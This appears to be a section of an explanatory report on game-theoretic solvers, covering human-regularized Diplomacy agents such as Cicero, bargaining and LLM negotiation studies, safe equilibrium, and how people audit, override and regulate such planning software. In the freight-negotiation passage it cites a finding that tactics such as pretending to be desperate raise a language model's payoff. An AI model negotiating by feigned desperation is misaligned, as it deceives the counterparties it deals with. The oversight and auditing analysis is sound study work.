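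### Keeping self-play close to human play

Later Diplomacy agents stayed compatible with people by paying a penalty for departing from human play. Researchers first train a model to predict human moves. Call its predicted probabilities τ, the anchor. A planning algorithm called piKL then looks for a strategy π that maximises

*u*(π) − λ*D*(π, τ),

where *u* is the expected payoff and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far π is from τ. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Given the other players' predicted behaviour, the best strategy chooses each action *a* with a probability proportional to

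τ(*a*) exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ),

where *Q*(*a*) is the action's average payoff. If the anchor gives every action the same probability, this is the quantal response formula with 1/λ in place of λ.

For example, suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but B is worth 0.1 more. The formula gives B a probability of 23% when λ = 0.1 and almost 100% when λ = 0.01.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach to build Diplodocus. During play, Diplodocus models the other players with a range of λ values, from 0.0001 to 0.1, but after the opening turn it chooses its own moves with λ = 0.0001. It therefore models others as following human habits to varying degrees, while choosing its own moves mainly to maximize its score.

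Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six human players, who knew a program was present but not which player it was. Each program played 50 games. The two versions had average scores of 27% and 26%, compared with 23% for a best response to the human model and 13% for DORA. The standard errors were three to four percentage points, so the lead over DORA is fairly convincing, but the lead over the best response could be due to chance. Bakhtin and colleagues also caution that the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players.

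Starting from human data wasn't enough without the penalty. In a separate test among many different agents, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%. An agent that started from human play and then trained by ordinary self-play scored 15%, and its moves had drifted away from human habits during training.

Cicero extended the approach to the full game, in which players negotiate in private messages before each turn. It uses piKL to predict everyone's moves from the board and the conversations, then chooses a move that does well against those predictions. A language model writes messages to fit the plan, and filters remove many messages that make no sense or would weaken Cicero's position.

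Cicero played 40 games in an online league in 2022 against players who had not been told it was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, more than twice its opponents' average of 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

This result is stronger evidence of tactical skill than of skill at negotiation. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages in each game. The most useful kind of message gained only 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did, a difference that could be due to chance. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Messages might matter more in games with people, but Cicero won nearly all of two dozen such games while being less persuasive than the human players.

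### When the human data don't fit

A human anchor helps only if the other parties behave like the people in the data. The human-start agent scored 36.3% against six SearchBots but only 3.2% against six copies of DORA. SearchBot scored 1.1% against six copies of DORA, and an agent trained only to imitate people scored 0.0%. None of these agents used the piKL penalty, but the results show that human conventions can work very badly among players who don't share them. A negotiating program trained on human talks could do just as badly if its counterpart is another program.

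The anchor can also rule out a good move because people rarely made it. Suppose the human model gives one move a probability of almost 1 and another a probability of one in a million. With λ = 0.1, the rare move would need to be worth about 1.4 more to become as likely as the common one, which is impossible if payoffs run from 0 to 1. With λ = 0.0001, an advantage of 0.0014 is enough. A weaker penalty therefore makes it easier to depart from human habits, including useful ones.

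Adding messages creates further gaps in the data. Bakhtin and colleagues found that a model trained only to imitate people could learn false connections between what players said and what they did. Cicero's language model also sometimes had difficulty writing messages for hostile plans, because people rarely announce an attack.

Cicero's developers had data from 125,261 games on one website, about 40,000 of them with messages. Data on this scale are hard to find elsewhere. Nobody has records of thousands of comparable ceasefire talks. A company may have many purchasing records, but suppliers could change their behaviour once they know a program is negotiating.

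### Bargaining with people for money

Solvers can also bargain reasonably well without human data when the game is simple. In *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023) tested five agents on Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players divide five to seven items. Each player has private values for the items, which total 10. The players have up to ten turns to agree, and both get nothing if they don't. Human participants earned money for their points.

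Four of the agents used policy-space response oracles, the solver that builds a pool of strategies by repeatedly training best responses. The researchers chose two of these four for the agent's own payoff against other agents, a third for the highest total payoff, and the fourth for the most equal division. The fifth agent learned by ordinary self-play.

People reached a deal with the agents in 96.2% of 547 games, compared with 99.8% of 483 games between people. In games between people, each player averaged 6.93 points.

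| Agent | Agent's average | Person's average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 6.50 | 5.86 |
| Competitive 1 | 5.49 | 5.14 |
| Competitive 2 | 5.54 | 6.00 |
| Cooperative | 6.17 | 6.71 |
| Fair | 5.98 | 7.39 |

Every agent earned less than people did when negotiating with each other. The two competitive agents, which the researchers had picked for their high payoffs, also earned less than the cooperative and fair ones. These differences are within the margins of error, but a developer who chose an agent by its results against other programs would have had no reason to expect them.

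### Solvers combined with language models

To use a solver in a conversation, researchers must turn it into a game with a limited number of moves. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) made each move an instruction to a language model, such as "use an assertive tone" or "propose Monday". One language model wrote the messages and another scored the outcomes. A regret-minimization solver then computed how often to use each instruction.

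The solver was tested on 200 generated games in each of three settings: scheduling meetings, trading fruit and debating. When one side switched from an unguided model to the solver's advice, its payoff rose by 0.037 in scheduling, 0.038 in fruit trading and 0.106 in debate. When both sides followed the advice, a side could gain between 0.009 and 0.024 on average by deviating from it.

Gemp and colleagues gave an early demonstration that a solver can guide a conversation, but the low gains from deviating apply only to the game they built. The same family of language models played both sides and scored the results. A real trader might use a tactic the game doesn't include, or value the fruit differently. They also acknowledge that their games gave both players the same payoffs and moves, unlike many real negotiations.

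*Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) reports what happened when a solver-based agent faced unfamiliar opponents in a competition. The agent computed its moves with formulas from game theory and used a language model only for the accompanying messages.

In the bargaining game, the players took turns proposing how to split a sum that could lose value each round. The agent used Ariel Rubinstein's equilibrium, which gives the proposer a share of

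(1 − δ<sub>opp</sub>) / (1 − δ<sub>me</sub>δ<sub>opp</sub>).

Each player's δ is the fraction of a payoff's value that remains if that player has to wait another round. The proposer can claim less when the opponent is more patient. The agent didn't know the opponent's δ, so it estimated the value from the opponent's offers.

In one case, a single offer moved the agent's estimate of its opponent's δ from 0.819 to 0.92, turning a fair opening into a large concession. If the agent's own δ is 0.9, for example, this change reduces its equilibrium share from 69% to 47%. The opponents that caused such jumps were erratic, so their offers were weak evidence of their patience. Arnold fixed this by making the agent change its estimate more slowly.

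The rules also differed from the model. Games with no stated limit ended around round 100, and players without a deal got nothing. An agent following the equilibrium for an endless game could still be holding out for a better offer when the game ended. Arnold made the agent accept any profitable offer near the hidden deadline.

In another game, a seller who knew a product's quality tried to persuade a buyer to purchase it. As in Kuhn's poker, the formula set a bluffing rate that left the buyer indifferent, here between buying and declining, but it assumed that the buyer judged each round separately. Real buyers remembered earlier rounds, and discovering one bluff could stop them from buying for the rest of the game, which cost the seller more than the bluff had earned.

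With these corrections, the agent finished 55th of 198 teams. Its peak rating was close to the median in bargaining and somewhat below it in persuasion. Its rating was clearly above the median only in price negotiation, where the agent used a rule for conceding gradually instead of an equilibrium. The competition didn't isolate the effect of the equilibrium formulas, so this doesn't prove that the simpler rule is better.

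Most other recent negotiating agents don't use an equilibrium solver. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes a freight-pricing system that sets prices with a fixed concession rule and uses a language model only for wording. It cites an earlier finding that tactics such as pretending to be desperate could raise a language model's payoff by 20%. A solver whose game includes only prices can't plan for such tactics.

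In other studies, language models choose the offers themselves. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) tested them as buyers and sellers of consumer goods. Two of the weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7b, closed more deals than average at every budget level but made less profit on them. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested 13 language-model agents. The leading models closed almost every possible deal but differed in how much they gained and how well they judged the other side. A model can therefore have a high deal rate and still bargain poorly. In the price example, a buyer who always offers 59 will almost always get a deal but gain only 1.

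*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) uses an equilibrium as a benchmark rather than as a strategy to play. In its supply-chain game, rational parties should agree within two rounds whenever a deal could benefit both. More capable language models achieved more of the possible gain and were less likely to accept contracts that left them worse off.

A company choosing between a solver and a language model would need to test both against the same opponents. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) offers a useful test design. It places nine language models in a market with rule-based, optimising and learned negotiators.

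### Safe equilibrium

*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) proposes a compromise between trusting the other party to be rational and preparing for the worst. The player assumes that, with probability ε, the opponent will choose whatever hurts the player most, and will otherwise play a best response to the player's strategy. The player chooses a best response to this mixture. The result is a Nash equilibrium strategy when ε is 0 and a maximin strategy when ε is 1. In games with more than two players, each opponent can have a different ε.

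Ganzfried's main example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, both get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, both get −10. In the equilibrium where both drivers randomise, each swerves 90% of the time. The maximin strategy is always to swerve, and it becomes the safe equilibrium strategy once ε exceeds 10%, so a driver who sees a modest chance of meeting someone reckless should always swerve.

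The safe equilibrium strategy, a compromise, can also differ from both the Nash and maximin strategies. In a security game with three targets, the Nash strategy protects the first target 31% of the time, and the maximin strategy protects it 61% of the time. The safe equilibrium strategy protects it 44% of the time when ε is between 0.314 and 0.569.

A safe equilibrium always exists, but computing one is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general-sum game. The player also has to choose ε, usually without much evidence.

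Ganzfried suggests that ε can also cover opponents who model the game differently or follow a different equilibrium. But the method doesn't solve the two bargaining examples. In the demand game, Bob can harm Ann most by demanding all 10, which leaves her with nothing whatever she demands. That possibility gives her no reason to change her demand, so the two can still make incompatible demands of 6 and 5 for any ε below 1. In the price example, the most harmful seller refuses every offer that would benefit the buyer, so the buyer still offers 41.

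In both cases, preparing for a plausible mistake works better than preparing for a hostile opponent. If the buyer's model includes a 30% chance that the seller's minimum is 45, offering 41 earns 13.3 on average and offering 46 earns 14. The solver therefore offers 46, and the deal goes through whichever minimum is correct.

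## What human overseers can check

Someone watching the solver in the price example would not notice its error, because an offer of 41 looks like ordinary hard bargaining. Solvers that randomise are even harder to supervise, because their correct strategies include moves that look like mistakes.

In Kuhn poker, a supervisor who saw the program bet a jack as first player couldn't tell whether it was bluffing at the right rate, bluffing too often or malfunctioning.

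### How a veto can make a schedule predictable

Suppose the two targets in the patrol example are gates, and each day the guard covers gate A with probability 0.60 and gate B otherwise. If the daily draws are independent, the guard has about a 60% chance of leaving gate A uncovered for five days in a row at some point in 150 days. A manager who found that gap in the records might wrongly suspect a fault.

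Now suppose the manager changes any schedule that keeps the guard at the same gate for more than two days in a row. After two days at A, the guard is certain to be at B on the third. An attacker who has worked out this rule can wait for those two days and then attack A, and the defender loses 10. Under the original schedule, the expected loss was at most 4.0.

Some overrides are clearly right, which is why ARMOR let the airport police require or forbid checkpoints. If the police learn that someone plans to attack gate A tomorrow, they should send the guard there even if the random schedule assigns the guard elsewhere, because they have information that isn't in the model. A manager who merely dislikes the look of a schedule has no such information.

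Requiring supervisors to enter their changes, with reasons, before they see the draw can discourage the second kind of override. The solver can then recompute the remaining probabilities around the change. If supervisors keep giving the same reason, it probably belongs in the model.

### What an audit takes

Suppose the guard should cover gate A on 60% of days but covers it on only 50%. An auditor who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall needs about

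((1.645√(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.842√(0.5 × 0.5)) / (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 150

days of records. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The auditor raises the alarm if the guard covered the gate on about 80 days or fewer, instead of the expected 90. A drop to 40% would take only about 37 days to detect, but a drop to 55% would take about 600.

Schedules are harder to audit when there are more possible placements. The airport police had 784 ways to place their dog patrols. If they chose one a day and all were equally likely, each would come up about once every two years, too rarely for an auditor to check its frequency. The auditor would have to count how often the dogs covered each terminal instead, which could miss patterns in how the teams were combined.

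Counting the guard's days at each gate can also miss a predictable schedule. Under the manager's two-day rule, the guard would cover gate A on about 53% of days, or 80 days in 150, which is right at the threshold for an alarm. Checking for streaks takes far fewer days, because a correct schedule has only a 2% chance of going 30 days without putting the guard at A three days in a row. But the auditor has to think of that pattern first, and testing many patterns produces false alarms.

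A quicker method is to have the software record the probabilities and the random number behind each draw. The auditor then needs only one day's records to repeat the draw and compare the result with where the guard went. The random numbers have to stay secret until the patrol is over, since anyone who saw them could work out the schedule.

These audits test whether the guard follows the computed strategy, not whether 60% is the right number. If the model understates A's value to the attacker, the guard can pass every audit while the defender loses far more than predicted. Overseers cannot audit frequencies for a war plan that commanders use once, because a single use doesn't show how often each option would be chosen.

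### Checking the inputs before use

People choose the payoffs, the list of moves and the assumptions about the opponent before the solver runs, so reviewers can check them without waiting for records. Best-response tests are worth running on the finished strategy, but they don't check whether the model matches the real game.

Reviewers can start by having independent teams write the payoffs. The reviewers should compare ratios instead of raw numbers, because a team that puts the attacker's values for A and B at 9 and 6 agrees completely with one that puts them at 6 and 4. If the teams disagree, planning for the whole range of their estimates is safer than averaging them. This check catches slips and unusual individual judgements but misses errors that the teams share. Two teams that read the same intelligence reports could both conclude that an enemy wants a war when it would prefer a ceasefire.

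The next check is to change the payoffs and solve the game again, as in the crisis example, to see whether the advice changes. Reviewers should also calculate how the original strategy performs under the changed payoffs, because comparing only the two solutions can make a serious error look minor. For example, if A's value to the attacker rises by 10%, the solver guards A 62% of the time instead of 60%, but the expected loss of the original patrol more than triples.

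Reviewers should also change several payoffs at once. If the defender guards A 62% of the time, the attacker still chooses B when A's value is 5% higher than expected or B's is 5% lower. When both are true, the attacker switches to A and the expected loss rises from 1.24 to 3.8. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten payoffs with three possible values each give 59,049 versions of the game. Reviewers can test a random sample, but even that may be expensive. A hundred versions would cost about $14,400 at the price of computing Pluribus's blueprint, and a few hundred thousand dollars at the price of training Ataraxos. Reviewers can use this check to find the payoffs that matter most, but not to determine which values are correct.

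A red team can look for moves missing from the simulator. It should be free to add anything the opponent might do or see, and to remove moves that the simulator wrongly allows. This addresses the omissions that did the most damage in the poker experiments. Adding only some of the missing moves can make the solver's new strategy worse than its old one, so reviewers should test both strategies against every move the red team finds.

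Two red teams working separately can also estimate how many moves they have both missed, with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team finds 12 moves, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's moves, which suggests it found about half of all moves, so there are about 20 in total. Together the teams found 16, so they missed about 4. The true number missed is probably higher, because a move that is hard for one team to imagine is usually hard for the other as well.

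Comparing the solver's strategy with a maximin strategy shows how much the user is relying on a prediction of the opponent. In the patrol example, the Stackelberg strategy loses 1.2 if the prediction is right and 4.0 if it is wrong, while maximin loses 1.67. The defender should therefore use the Stackelberg strategy only if the prediction is at least 83% likely to be right.

This comparison does not reveal missing attacker moves or errors in the defender's own payoffs, because both strategies depend on the moves and payoffs in the model. It is also a poor guide when the parties share interests, as in the crisis example.

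Finally, users can decide in advance what would make them stop using the strategy, and what they would use instead. Suppose the model predicts that nine attacks in ten will be on B. If the model is right, the chance that three or more of the first five attacks will be on A is less than 1%, so seeing that many would be a good reason to replace the patrol plan with the maximin schedule. An attack that isn't in the model would also be a good reason.

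The conditions for withdrawing the program shouldn't depend on its own estimate of how well it is doing, since KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% until shortly before it lost. Withdrawal conditions can catch errors that every earlier check missed, but only after something has gone wrong. They offer little protection where the first attack may be a disaster, or where an attacker deliberately behaves as the model predicts until launching a serious attack.

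### How people respond to machine advice

These checks depend on people who are willing to disagree with the software when they have good reason. People can fail by relying too much on an automated system (automation bias) or by rejecting its advice when they should trust it (algorithm aversion). Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system, even when a human formally makes the decision.

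*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest national security experiment on how people rely on automated advice, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. Those with a little knowledge of AI relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course on AI might therefore make some overseers too trusting.

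Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. Either result was plausible beforehand, since West Point teaches cadets about AI and its limits, but officers also expect to make fast decisions in combat, which could have encouraged them to defer to software.

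The researchers can't prove that training was the reason, and fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets took part. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", though he thought similar training could help other personnel.

A good record may make overseers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently very accurate tools than with tools whose accuracy varied. A solver that has produced hundreds of sensible schedules could therefore receive the least scrutiny when conditions change and its model no longer fits.

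Rejecting good advice can be just as harmful as following bad advice. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

People may both underweight an AI's advice and rely on it too much in the same task. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, but also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in that experiment automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction.

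Using a solver's reported exploitability as a measure of confidence when deciding which cases to automate would be dangerous if the game is misspecified. The solver can report an exploitability close to zero however wrong the payoffs are, so users might automate the cases that most need a person.

All three experiments used tasks with a right answer, such as whether a claim is true. Someone overseeing a random patrol has no such answer to compare with each day's schedule, so the results may not carry over. People will probably still check a solver's assumptions more carefully when they have time, which is another reason to check them before deployment, since there may be less time afterward. In the war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System, a targeting aid that isn't an equilibrium solver, to get information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

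### What the rules cover

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. Developers must also test each system "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", which resembles a best-response test outside the simulator. For weapons that need senior approval, a substantial change in expected enemy countermeasures can trigger a new review.

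These requirements probably don't apply to most planning software. The 2023 directive excludes autonomous systems that aren't weapon systems, as well as unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities, so it probably doesn't cover a program that proposes plans for a commander to choose from. It could cover software that directs armed drones, especially if the software can select and attack targets without further human involvement.

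CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the definition should explicitly include software that selects targets and directs force, because people still tend to associate the directive with drones and munitions. The proposed wording depends on whether a system can select and attack targets without a human operator, so it would probably not cover a planning aid whose proposals a commander has to approve, even if those proposals were based on badly wrong payoffs.

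The directive's scope may change. On June 5, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by September 3 and review it every year. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending and argued that the directive needed tighter definitions more than a complete rewrite.

The memorandum itself is broader and covers all the AI that national security agencies adopt. It requires this AI to be robust, which it defines as maintaining performance under varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". A solver given a game with wrong payoffs or missing moves could fail that requirement. The AI must also be controllable, meaning that people can monitor its operation and outcomes and correct it. People can do this for a daily patrol, but by the time they can observe the outcome of a war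 plan, it may be too late to make corrections.

The memorandum also gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods for review. Those methods would be a good place to require independent payoffs and red-team additions to the list of moves.

Congress may put part of the directive into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require personnel to exercise appropriate human judgement. That standard doesn't specify what they should examine, so a commander could meet it by carefully reviewing a plan without seeing the payoffs the solver used to produce it.

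The Pentagon may also be less able to check such systems than it was. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, report that it has sharply cut its department-wide efforts to test major weapons systems and assess the risk of civilian harm. They also question whether it can get enough data from vendors to monitor proprietary systems. To monitor an equilibrium solver, it would need data that includes the payoffs, the list of moves and the simulator, so a buyer should secure access to these in the contract.

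The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies them. It does cover ordinary police work, including military systems later used for policing. A patrol scheduler would face the Act's strictest requirements only if its use is on the list of high-risk uses. For those uses, the Act requires providers to design systems so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias and can disregard or override the output. The power to override a randomised schedule is useful only if overseers understand how their vetoes could help an attacker.

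### The Air Force's claims for WarMatrix

The U.S. Air Force says its wargaming system, WarMatrix, provides "transparency, auditability and speed". *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (U.S. Air Force, 2026) describes the system's first operational use, in a two-week wargame with more than 150 participants that ended on March 27, 2026. WarMatrix recorded decisions, evidence and analytical results, and the Air Force reports that it also made the refereeing repeatable. The announcement includes no audit results. The 2023 directive's auditability requirement probably doesn't apply to WarMatrix because it is a wargaming tool rather than a weapon.

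Such records could still help a reviewer trace why a simulated battle went as it did and rerun it with one assumption changed. But even a complete record doesn't show that the game accurately modeled the real situation.

The same is true of the explanations that the Pentagon's 2026 call requires from planning software. In the crisis example, "strike, because Red will strike" accurately explains the solver's advice. To judge that advice, the commander also needs to know that Red strikes in the model because someone assumed Red's payoffs were the opposite of Blue's. An audit trail for a solver should therefore record who chose each payoff and on what evidence, which enemy moves the team left out, and how the advice changed when reviewers tried other assumptions.
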